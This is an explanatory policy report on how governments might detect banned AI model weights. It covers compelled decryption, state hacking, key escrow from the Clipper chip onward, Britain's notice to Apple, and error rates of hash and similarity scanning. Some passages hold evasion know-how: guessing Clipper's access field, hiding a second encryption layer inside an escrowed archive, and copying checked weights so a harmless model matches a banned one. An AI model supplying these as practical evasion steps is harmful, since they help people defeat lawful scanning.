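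The power does not reliably open archives. In the year to March 2009, according to the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, the authorities served 15 notices and 11 people failed to comply. Prosecutors charged seven of them, and courts convicted two. Those figures are old and small, though later official reports still recorded dozens of approvals a year. A suspect also has a reason to refuse if they expect a longer sentence for what is in the archive than for refusing to open it.

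The English Court of Appeal held in 2008 that an encryption key exists independently of the suspect's will, much like the key to a locked drawer. It accepted that knowing the key could be incriminating, but thought trial judges could deal with any unfairness by excluding evidence.

American courts are divided. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, and unlocking a drive can amount to testimony because it shows that the person knows the password and controls the files. However, in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel an act that reveals only a "foregone conclusion", something the government already knows. Courts disagree about what it must already know before it can compel someone to decrypt a device:

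| What the government must already know | Courts |
|---|---|
| That the suspect knows the password | The highest courts of Massachusetts (2014 and 2019), New Jersey (2020) and Illinois (2023) |
| Which files are on the device | The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (2012) and Indiana's highest court (2020) |
| Nothing is enough, because the exception does not cover passwords | Pennsylvania's highest court (2019) |

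The US Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey and Pennsylvania decisions, so the answer depends on where the suspect is.

Evidence from hashes can matter under the stricter rule. In one federal case, investigators found signs that a former Philadelphia police officer had downloaded thousands of files whose hashes matched known abuse images. The files were apparently on encrypted external drives. A court ordered the man to unlock them and jailed him for contempt when he said he had forgotten the passwords. An appeals court upheld the order in 2017, partly because of the hash evidence. By the time the same court ruled in 2020 that the law allowed such detention for only 18 months, he had spent more than four years in jail.

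A scan that finds only an encrypted archive does not show which files are inside or who knows the password. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a hosting site's record that the suspect had downloaded a prohibited model.

### Hacking a suspect's device

Police don't need to ask for the password if they can secretly install software on the suspect's computer. The software can record the password as the suspect types it, or copy the weights while the model is running. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 calls this "equipment interference". A police force normally needs a warrant issued by its chief officer and approved by a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. For most criminal investigations, the warrant must be necessary to prevent or detect serious crime, and the intrusion must be proportionate.

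Software that can capture a suspect's password is far more intrusive for the suspect than a hash check, because it can usually read messages and medical letters as well, including those of anyone else who uses the computer. But it isn't installed on most other people's devices, whereas a compulsory scanner would be.

The number of people affected depends on the warrant, and one warrant can cover thousands. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child abuse images, and ran it for about two weeks. Under a single warrant, the FBI sent software to more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. The software collected information that helped identify visitors but did not search their files.

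Hacking also puts people who are not under investigation at risk. It often relies on a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed, and an agency that keeps the flaw secret leaves the software's other users exposed. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it favours secrecy. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by using a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had exploited until someone stole its tools. Microsoft had issued a fix by then, but many organisations had not installed it.

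Hacking can be used to investigate a known suspect, but it cannot find one among millions of computer owners. Each operation takes skilled staff, and using a security flaw widely makes it more likely that somebody will notice and fix it.

### Treating large unreadable files as suspect

A state could instead order cloud companies to report large encrypted files and require their owners to explain them. Suppose a country has 100 million computer users. Two million of them keep an encrypted file of more than 10 gigabytes for ordinary reasons, and another 5,000 use one to store prohibited weights. Reporting every such file would flag 400 innocent people for each person with a prohibited model.

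Innocent people could clear themselves only by decrypting their files, which would be impossible for anyone who had forgotten the password. Those who did decrypt them would expose their backups, photographs or clients' records to an official, so the search would lose the main advantage of hash matching.

The rule would also conflict with other laws. The EU's general data protection law lists encryption among the measures that organisations should take, where appropriate, to protect personal data. A clinic that encrypted its patients' records to comply with that law would look suspicious under the rule. Legislators would probably exempt businesses, but that would exempt a great deal of storage.

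An encrypted file's size and date mean little on their own and are more useful as supporting evidence. If a hosting site's records showed that someone had downloaded a prohibited model, and an encrypted file of about the same size appeared in that person's account an hour later, a judge might reasonably allow a search.

### Whether investigators could break the encryption

Nobody has a practical way to break AES. The best attack on the full version with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The attack would still take about 2<sup>126</sup> steps, or roughly 2.7 trillion years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second.

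Investigators have a better chance of guessing the password from which the software derives the key than of guessing the key itself. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a system that tested 100,000 a second would try them all in 24 days. But investigators have to attack each archive separately, and they may fail.

AI has recently made progress against several kinds of encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an improved attack on a weakened form of AES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and the attack works against seven rounds but not the full ten. It also requires the attacker to have 2<sup>105</sup> blocks of their own choosing encrypted under the owner's key, which police who have seized an archive cannot do.

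On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

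The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He also said the discovery was separate from the research Anthropic had published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the lattice result has little immediate practical relevance because using it would require an impossibly large quantum computer.

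The best public clue to the unnamed algorithms is a list of methods the NSA told operators to look for. All are public-key methods, which use a public key and a secret one. Computers use them to agree on a shared key over the internet and to check signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. RSA, an older kind, is not on the list.

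Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA. But Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that "a reliable source" has since told him that someone has broken P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, and that other things are safe for now. He adds that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness against a real system.

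The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The statement leaves unclear which current methods are affected. Soghoian points out that it names no algorithms and that its reassurance seems to concern only Anthropic's published research.

Symmetric encryption is probably not affected. The NSA's list includes no symmetric methods, and Schneier's source supports the same conclusion, though none of these statements explicitly confirms that AES is unaffected. An archive locked with AES and a password would therefore probably be as hard to open as before.

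Some encrypted storage services could be more exposed because they protect each file's symmetric key with a public-key method, partly so that customers can share files. Anyone who broke that method could recover the key without attacking AES. But Martin reports that Whitehouse expected the newly found threat to remain "the domain of national security". An attack that only intelligence agencies could carry out might help them open a particular suspect's files, but it would not let a scanner read everyone's.

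Encryption could quickly stop hiding files from a scan. Finding a publishable attack with AI takes about $100,000 and a week of work, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, so researchers will test AES much harder. If they found a cheap way to break it, a scan could read encrypted archives, but so could anyone who stole a laptop or broke into a cloud company.

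## Key escrow and government access to encrypted storage

A government that cannot break encryption could require companies to keep a spare key. This arrangement, called key escrow, would let investigators open an encrypted archive without asking the owner for a password or hacking the owner's computer. The United States made the first serious attempt at it in 1993, and most of today's arguments about escrow date from that attempt.

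### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to switch to a chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T, later explained how this Clipper chip worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011):

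1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret, the unit key. Two government agencies each held one share of that key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which encrypted the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field". It contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a key that all Clipper chips shared.
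4. Investigators with a wiretap order recorded the call and the field, opened the field and read the serial number. They then asked both agencies for their shares, rebuilt the unit key, and used it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Neither share was useful alone. Suppose one agency held 1011 and the other 0110. The key has a 1 wherever the shares differ, so it is 1101. Someone who stole only the first share of a real key would still have to consider all 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys, about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. But once the agencies released both shares, investigators could decrypt every call they had recorded from that chip, including calls the order did not cover.

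The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field, which was meant to stop users from evading key escrow by sending a false one. But the chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check the field properly. Blaze found that it relied on the checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A program could therefore send the chip random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts, or roughly 40 minutes on the card Blaze tested. The user could then hold an encrypted conversation with any ordinary Clipper device, and investigators who opened the field would find a useless key.

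The flaw in Clipper, which Blaze published in 1994, helped users evade the police but did not let outsiders listen to calls. The standards agency NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic design objective and that private companies could choose whether to use it. An NSA official added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose a simpler method. That was a fair answer to Blaze but also a good argument against Clipper, since the simplest method was to use a different encryption product.

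AT&T was the only company that ever sold a full product using Clipper, for more than $1,000 per unit. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on escrow, but wiretaps still worked. According to Blaze, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of end-to-end encrypted messaging, and they cover calls and messages, not files stored on a disk.

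### What the security experts objected to

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Abelson, Anderson and Blaze, concluded in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that any key escrow system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without escrow. Most of them returned to the subject in 2015, when the FBI and the British prime minister were asking for access again. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that the damage from such access would be greater than in 1997, because much more of the economy depended on encryption.

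The 1997 report's simplest objection to key escrow is that a store of keys attracts thieves. Someone who copies an escrow agent's key may be able to open everyone's files, not just one person's. Splitting keys between agents makes theft harder, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the pieces still have to be put together quickly. Under American rules at the time, agents were expected to answer a request within two hours, day or night, after checking the officer's identity and the court order, including its target and dates. The United States alone had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might make such requests.

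Complexity is the second problem. Even ordinary encryption software often contains serious mistakes, and escrow adds more parts that can fail. An error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, left 17% of websites open to data theft and went unnoticed for two years. Mistakes in an escrow system might last longer, because the police would use it in secret and outsiders would have trouble testing it.

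Escrow also removes forward secrecy, the property that old messages stay safe if a key later leaks. Modern messaging programs achieve this by creating a new key for each conversation and destroying it afterwards. An escrow agent must be able to recover the key later, so a thief might recover it too. This objection is strong for messages but weak for stored files, because anyone who keeps an encrypted archive must keep some way of opening it, so the archive lacks forward secrecy even without escrow.

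Key escrow is also easier to justify for stored data than for communications. Abelson and colleagues accepted in 1997 that businesses sometimes want spare keys to stored data, for example when an employee leaves, but that hardly anyone needs the key to a finished telephone call. Many companies already keep such keys for their laptops, and Windows often saves a home computer's recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account. But a manager who recovers a colleague's key usually knows the colleague and has no reason to hide the recovery, whereas a government wants secret access to strangers' files. That secrecy prevents the owner from noticing a mistake or a fraud.

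The usual proposal for archives is to attach a second copy of the file's key, encrypted with the escrow agent's public key. An archive that had depended only on AES and a good password would then also depend on a public-key method. The discoveries that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 apparently weaken some of those methods. If an escrow system had used a weakened method, officials would have to replace the attached key on every archive in the country, including those on offline drives, and any copies already stolen would stay exposed.

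The 2015 report says jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to government access. If Britain can demand access from an American company, so can China, and the company would have to decide which governments to trust or leave the countries it refused. Governments that spy on one another would all have to trust a shared escrow agent. Separate keys for each country would not cover a traveller's laptop unless border officers installed something on it.

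### When outsiders used the police's access

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. They used wiretapping functions built into a Vodafone Greece telephone switch for lawful investigations. The functions were supposed to be off because Vodafone had not yet bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps, but the intruders turned them on and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones.

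Insiders can do the same. Abelson and colleagues recount that between 1996 and 2006, employees of Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists. They also report that when the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet the government's wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

The most serious known case came in 2024, when American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service with that information could learn which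 of its agents the FBI was watching. Within weeks, officials from both agencies advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

None of these cases involved escrowed keys. The calls were not end-to-end encrypted, and the public accounts of Salt Typhoon do not establish that the hackers first got in through the wiretapping systems. A few known failures also don't show how often such systems fail, since thousands of telephone companies run them and a successful spy may never be caught. The cases are still good evidence that people other than the police may use access built for the police. A breach of an escrow system for storage could do more damage, because a wiretap captures calls only from the day it starts, while a stolen storage key may open years of old files at once.

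### Proposals to unlock one device at a time

The best technical answers to these objections avoid a central store of users' keys. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, publicised one in 2018. When the owner sets a passcode, the phone encrypts a copy with the manufacturer's public key and stores it. Police who have seized the phone and obtained a warrant make it display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the manufacturer. The manufacturer checks the warrant, decrypts the passcode with a secret key kept in a vault, and sends it back. Unlocking the phone this way makes it permanently read-only, so the police cannot plant evidence and the owner can tell that somebody has opened it.

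This is much safer than Clipper because a thief would need both the manufacturer's secret key and the phone itself, so nobody could use the system to read millions of people's files remotely. In the same year, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed that the phone should unlock only after someone had possessed it for a long period, such as 72 hours. This would prevent a secret search while the owner was at dinner.

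Ozzie argued that companies already protect keys of similar value, such as those for signing software updates. Critics replied that companies use signing keys rarely and can guard them very tightly. If each of 17,000 American agencies sent ten phones a year, a manufacturer would have to use the unlocking key about 466 times a day. The scheme also relies on a tamper-proof part inside the phone, and sellers of phone-cracking tools have repeatedly bypassed such parts.

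The computer scientist Eran Tromer found a subtler problem. An attacker could copy the encrypted passcode from a victim's phone onto a doctored phone and arrange for the police to seize the doctored one. The police would get the victim's passcode from the manufacturer and type it into the doctored phone, which would send it to the attacker. Designers could probably fix this fault, but Tromer found it soon after hearing about the scheme, which supports the experts' warning that escrow systems fail in ways their designers do not expect.

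### Britain's notice to Apple

The British government's approach, by contrast, is to order a company to stay able to read its customers' files. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can serve a "technical capability notice" that requires a company to remain able to help investigators. Investigators still need separate legal authority to obtain a particular person's data.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice, aimed at Advanced Data Protection, iCloud's optional end-to-end encryption. Apple withdrew the setting for British users later that month. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes court documents indicating that the order originally covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

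American politicians objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Less than two months later the Financial Times reported a second notice, which covered only "British users". Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that this could mean residents, citizens or anyone in the country. The campaign group is bringing its own case against these notices alongside Apple's. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and the company began another in July 2026.

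For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not give ministers power over which security features a company offers (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

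After the ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This argument has some merit, because Apple already holds the keys under iCloud's default settings and most customers appear to accept that. Britain did not force Apple to build a new store of keys. Apple seems to have met the demand by withdrawing the setting, and it says it has never built a back door.

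The people who lost the most are those who had a reason to want Apple's stronger encryption setting, such as journalists, lawyers and people hiding from violent partners. British users can no longer turn it on. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple had not set a deadline by 19 November. Anyone who gets Apple's keys, whether with a warrant or by theft, will then be able to read their backups, photographs and notes. The change affects every British customer, most of whom no investigator will ever want to search.

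If a British customer stores a prohibited model in iCloud Drive without encrypting it first, Apple could now read and hash the file. Nothing made public about the notice suggests that it requires Apple to scan for such files.

### The European Union's plans

In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap for giving police "lawful and effective" access to data. It covers how long companies must keep records, interception across borders, and tools for examining seized devices, but it does not propose compulsory escrow. The Commission promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, to look for forms of access that would protect security and fundamental rights. It also promised better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

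The work has continued alongside the argument over scanning messages. In September 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026) presented an assessment, made with Europol, of technologies such as encrypted computing, which processes data without revealing it. In July the European Parliament moved to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the temporary scanning rules, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). A law that required access to end-to-end encrypted services would probably face strong resistance there.

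Better decryption tools for seized devices would not weaken anyone else's encryption. They would help investigators if a suspect had chosen a weak password, but would not open a well-protected archive.

### What escrow would do for a search for weights

Suppose a country requires every cloud storage company to escrow its customers' keys. Someone with a prohibited model encrypts it at home with 7-Zip, a free archive program, and uploads the result. Investigators with a warrant use the escrowed key to remove the company's encryption, but the 7-Zip archive underneath has no escrowed key. They still have to guess the password, hack the computer or order the owner to open the file.

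Escrow would still catch people who did not take that extra step. In a 2018 essay that Martin recalls, British intelligence officials argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew a system of access existed. This is plausible for messaging, where a criminal who switches has to persuade everyone else to switch too, but less so for storage, where someone hiding a file can switch alone.

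Carefully designed escrow can help to investigate a suspect, but it cannot support a scan of everyone's files, because its safeguards depend on rare use. The better schemes require a judge to approve each request, two agencies to release their shares of the key, or an officer to hold the device. Checking 100 million accounts just once a year would mean using escrowed keys about 274,000 times a day, and no judge could consider each case. The government would have to automate the process and keep the keys permanently online, which is the arrangement security experts fear most.

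The big cloud companies let customers control their own encryption keys and run programs in sealed hardware that the provider cannot inspect, as Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*. A customer could store and run a prohibited model there without the company being able to read it. An escrow law would have to make the companies redesign these services, which banks and hospitals use to protect their own records. Lu argues that forcing cloud companies to write decryption tools would also probably be compelled speech in the United States.

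### Banning encryption without escrow

To reach the 7-Zip archive, a government would have to ban encryption that has no escrowed key. The US House intelligence committee approved a similar measure in September 1997. Its version of a bill would have required encryption products sold in the country from 2000 to give the authorities access, but it never became law. More than 800 encryption products already existed worldwide when Abelson and colleagues wrote that year, and many more programs include encryption now.

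| What a ban would cover | Lawful uses | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Archive programs such as 7-Zip | Sending tax or medical records | The developers would have to add escrow, and old copies would become illegal |
| Disk encryption in Linux | Protecting laptops and company servers | Every version of a free operating system would need escrow |
| Backup programs that encrypt before uploading | Keeping files safe if a cloud company loses data | Users would have to encrypt their old backups again |
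| End-to-end encrypted storage such as Proton Drive | Protecting clients' and patients' files | Foreign companies would have to comply or leave |
| Programming libraries such as OpenSSL | Securing websites, payments and other software | Authorities would have to control what programmers build with them |

Encryption libraries are the hardest tools to bring under an escrow mandate. A programmer can use one to write a working encryption tool in a few dozen lines, and textbooks describe AES in enough detail to implement it without a library. Legislators could ban only unescrowed storage and leave communications alone, but the same code encrypts both, so they would have to make it illegal to use a common tool in a particular way on one's own computer.

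Detecting violations would also be difficult. Software could check that each archive carried a valid escrow field. Clipper used a similar check, but its checksum was short enough that people could guess a valid field. A modern system could prevent this with a much longer checksum or a digital signature, but someone could still encrypt a model with an old program and put the result inside a properly escrowed archive. The archive would pass every check, and investigators would discover the second layer of encryption only when they opened it.

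A ban might still help prosecutors who found an archive they could not open, because they could charge its owner with using illegal encryption without proving what was inside. Somebody hiding a CSA image-generator might accept that risk if the sentence were shorter than the five years for possessing the model. The charge would also apply to an innocent owner of an old encrypted backup, unless the law exempted files made before the ban. Anyone could then claim that an archive was old, because a computer's owner can change the date on a file.

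## How often lawful models would be flagged

Even a scanner that can read every file, whether with escrowed keys or from inside the owner's computer, will report some people who have done nothing wrong. Two different files might share a hash, the hash list might include something lawful, or a method designed to catch altered copies might flag a lawful model as a banned one. Accidental hash matches are too rare to matter, but the other two mistakes could affect a great many people.

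### Accidental matches

A SHA-256 code is 256 bits long, so there are 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>, possible codes. A scan that compared 10<sup>15</sup> files (a million on each of a billion devices) with a list of 10<sup>6</sup> prohibited files would make 10<sup>21</sup> comparisons. Dividing by the number of possible codes gives a chance of about 10<sup>−56</sup> that even one lawful file matches by accident.

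Deliberate matches are a separate problem, but only for older methods. Researchers have been able to make two different files with the same code under MD5 since 2004 and under SHA-1 since 2017. Someone could use this to publish a harmless file and a prohibited one that share a code. Nobody has made two such files under SHA-256. A programming mistake in the scanner is far more likely than a false match under SHA-256.

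### Lawful files on the list

In January 2022 Emily Dolson, an assistant professor at Michigan State University, found that Google Drive had restricted a file for copyright infringement. The file contained only the number 1, according to Neowin's *Overbearing Google Drive flagging innocent files as copyright infringement*. TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Flags Text Files With “1” or “0” As Copyright Infringements* describes a successful attempt to reproduce the error. Google flagged several publicly shared single-digit files within an hour, including one with only a 0. The files stayed in the owner's account, but Google wrote in an email that "a review cannot be requested for this restriction." Chris Jefferson, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, made about 2,000 files, each containing one number between −1,000 and 1,000, and Google flagged around ten of them.

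A plausible explanation is that pirated software or films had come bundled with tiny text files, and the hashes of those files went onto a list with the rest. Every file that contains only a 1 has the same hash, so even a perfect matching system would have flagged them all because of the error in the list.

The same mistake could easily happen with models, because people usually download a model as a folder of many files. Some folders include an empty file, and all empty files have the same SHA-256 code. If that code got onto the list, the scan would flag practically every computer in the country. A less obvious danger is that related models share vocabulary files, so listing a prohibited model's vocabulary file could flag lawful models too.

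Ignoring small files would prevent most of these errors, but not all. The image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use a text encoder from Google, which turns the user's description into numbers. Hobbyists often download this encoder as a single file of about 9.8 gigabytes. If police seized a folder containing a version of FLUX.1 that an offender had tuned to make abuse images, the largest files in it might include the encoder, which many people have for ordinary reasons. Similarly, someone who fine-tunes only the last few layers of a language model may leave several of its numbered parts identical to those the original developer published.

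The people compiling the list could catch most shared files by checking each code against those that Hugging Face publishes for lawful models. They would also have to check that each remaining file belongs to a prohibited model, and police do not always check their lists. In 2025 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, told the hosting company Flokinet that its server held child pornography and asked it to remove the material urgently. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the two links led to a film about the composer Hans Zimmer and a song by a Spanish opera singer. The service had also been offline for half a year. Flokinet pointed out the mistake within two hours, but the BKA took four days to withdraw the notice, after a journalist asked about it.

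The BKA said that when cases involve large amounts of data, it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks hosts to delete the material. A police force that collected model files this way would list whatever offenders discuss or share, including the unmodified image generators they start from, which are among the most widely downloaded models in the world.

### People who are allowed to keep a banned model

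A correct match can still flag a lawful owner, such as a government tester, a university researcher or someone who compiles the list. Suppose 200 authorised laboratories each keep copies on 25 laptops, servers and backup accounts, while 10,000 other people hold the model unlawfully on one device each. If the scan finds every copy, 5,000 of its 15,000 matches, or a third, will be lawful. The scanner could ignore registered devices, but a thief could use the register to find dangerous models. An owner who did not know what a file contained might also have a defence, as under the British law.

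Differences between countries' laws can make correct matches irrelevant too. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house for suspected child abuse. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375, or 48%, were not (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024*, 2025). In 2023, 50% of 180,287 reports were irrelevant (BKA and Bundestag, 2025). In June 2026 the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day, and about half were irrelevant (Meister, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, 2026).

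These figures do not mean that the software was wrong half the time, because a report may concern a picture that breaks a company's rules or American law but not German law, and the totals combine hash matches with other kinds of report. The figures are also a poor measure of how useful the correct reports are. The BDK, a police union that opposes compulsory scanning of messages, says a considerable share of child pornography investigations begin with leads from companies' detection software. But only about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports reached state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, although one case can combine several reports.

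The German share of irrelevant reports cannot be applied to model weights, but the same legal mismatch could occur. If the United States banned a Chinese model that stayed legal in Germany, an American cloud company using one list worldwide would report German customers for keeping a legal file.

### Telling a banned model from its relatives

A government would need similarity matching to catch rounded or repacked copies, and Abelson and colleagues point out that such matching makes some mistakes even with images. It would be harder with models because many lawful ones are closely related. By 2025, Alibaba had counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from its Qwen family.

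The obvious method is to measure how far apart two models' weights are. Rounding a model to half a byte per weight typically shifts each weight by about a tenth of the size of a typical weight, while light fine-tuning may shift it by only a hundredth. If a government banned a fine-tuned version of a lawful model, a rounded copy of the banned version would then be about ten times further from it than the lawful original is. Any threshold loose enough to flag the rounded copy would also flag the original, and probably most other models derived from it.

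A better method would look at the direction of the change. Call the lawful original *B* and the banned version *P*, and let *D* = *P* − *B* be the changes that fine-tuning made. For any file *F* from the same family, the scanner could calculate

score = Σ(*F* − *B*)*D* ÷ Σ*D*<sup>2</sup>

where Σ means adding up over all the weights it checks. The banned model scores 1 and the lawful original scores 0. Rounding errors point in all directions, so they mostly cancel out. If they are ten times as large as the fine-tuning changes, their effect on the score is about 10/√*n* for *n* weights. Checking a million weights out of 27 billion would therefore give a score accurate to about 0.01, which is easily enough to tell a rounded copy of the banned model from a rounded copy of the original.

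In-between scores would be harder to interpret. Hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights, so an even blend of the banned version and the lawful original would score 0.5. Two people who train the same original on similar examples may also push many weights in similar directions without copying each other. Someone would have to decide which scores count as possession, because measuring the files more precisely would not settle that question.

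In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University compared 210 pairs of open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. But a test this small cannot distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. The method would also count a lawful relative of a banned model as related, so if a ban covers only one version of a model, the error rate that matters is how often the method flags the lawful versions.

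### Why rare errors produce many wrong flags

Even a low error rate can overwhelm the correct matches when prohibited models are rare. Suppose a country or group of countries scans one billion devices, of which 10,000 hold prohibited weights. The scan detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest:

- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- Wrong flags: 999,990,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000
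- Share of flags that are correct: 9,000 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 8%

About eleven innocent owners would come under suspicion for every guilty one. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Devices wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
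| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 9,000 | 99% |

Half the flags would be correct at an error rate of about 1 in 111,000. The share of correct flags also depends on how many devices hold the banned model. If a million did, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce about 100,000 wrong flags, but the scan would also produce 900,000 correct ones, so 90% of flags would be correct.

Wrong flags would fall mainly on programmers, researchers and hobbyists who keep AI models on their devices. Most computers contain no large AI model, so similarity matching would be unlikely to flag them. If 10 million of the billion devices held one, 100,000 wrong flags would affect 1% of those devices, compared with an average of 0.01% across all devices. Someone who experiments with many models would face a much higher risk than someone who keeps one.

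The concentration makes accuracy somewhat easier to test. To keep wrong flags to 1 in 10 million devices overall, the scanner could make at most one mistake per 100,000 devices that hold a model. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, so the developers would need about 300,000 such tests. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025, but these may not resemble the ones people train privately, and a thousand copies of the same model count as only one test.

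Mistakes would also come in bursts. If the scanner wrongly matched a popular lawful model to a banned one, it would flag everyone who had that model, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in a day. Correcting the list would clear them all at once, but by then companies might have closed some of their accounts and police might have taken some of their computers.

### Making a harmless file match

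In August 2021, soon after Apple announced its photo scanner, a programmer extracted the matching method, NeuralHash, from existing Apple software and published it. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, produced a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photograph of a dog. Others then released tools that could change an ordinary picture until its code matched a chosen target.

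Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow then looked for accidental matches in ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.4 million photographs. He found two pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code among roughly a trillion possible pairs. This fits Apple's claim that accidental matches would be rare. Apple said the extracted software was not the final version, and that its servers would check any matches with a second, secret method before an employee saw them.

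Someone who knew which million weights the scanner checked could manipulate the score described above by copying those weights from the banned version into a harmless relative. The relative would then score 1, although only 0.004% of its weights had changed and it would behave much as before. An exact hash of a weights file is not open to this attack. A cloud company could prevent it by choosing different weights for each scan, but a scanner on home computers would have to carry the reference numbers, so an attacker could study them.

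### What thresholds and reviewers can fix

Supporters of scanning reply that a system can wait for several matches before reporting anyone, and that a person can check the result. Both measures work well against random errors.

Because one banned model is enough for an offence, a threshold would have to count matching parts of a model, not matching models. Suppose each of a model's 12 parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. A system that reported any single match would wrongly flag about 1.2% of lawful models. Requiring three matching parts would cut the rate to about 1 in 4.5 million if the errors were independent. But they would not be, because a lawful relative of a banned model tends to resemble it in every part. A threshold would therefore do little for people who have these related models, whom similarity matching is most likely to flag.

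Human review would be affordable. About 30 full-time employees could check the earlier example's 109,000 flags in a year if each flag took half an hour. Facebook alone had 15,000 human moderators when Abelson and colleagues wrote. If the reviewers were right 95% of the time, they would dismiss 95,000 of the wrong flags and confirm 8,550 of the correct ones. About 63% of the remaining flags would be correct, compared with 8% before review, but the police would still receive 5,000 reports about innocent people.

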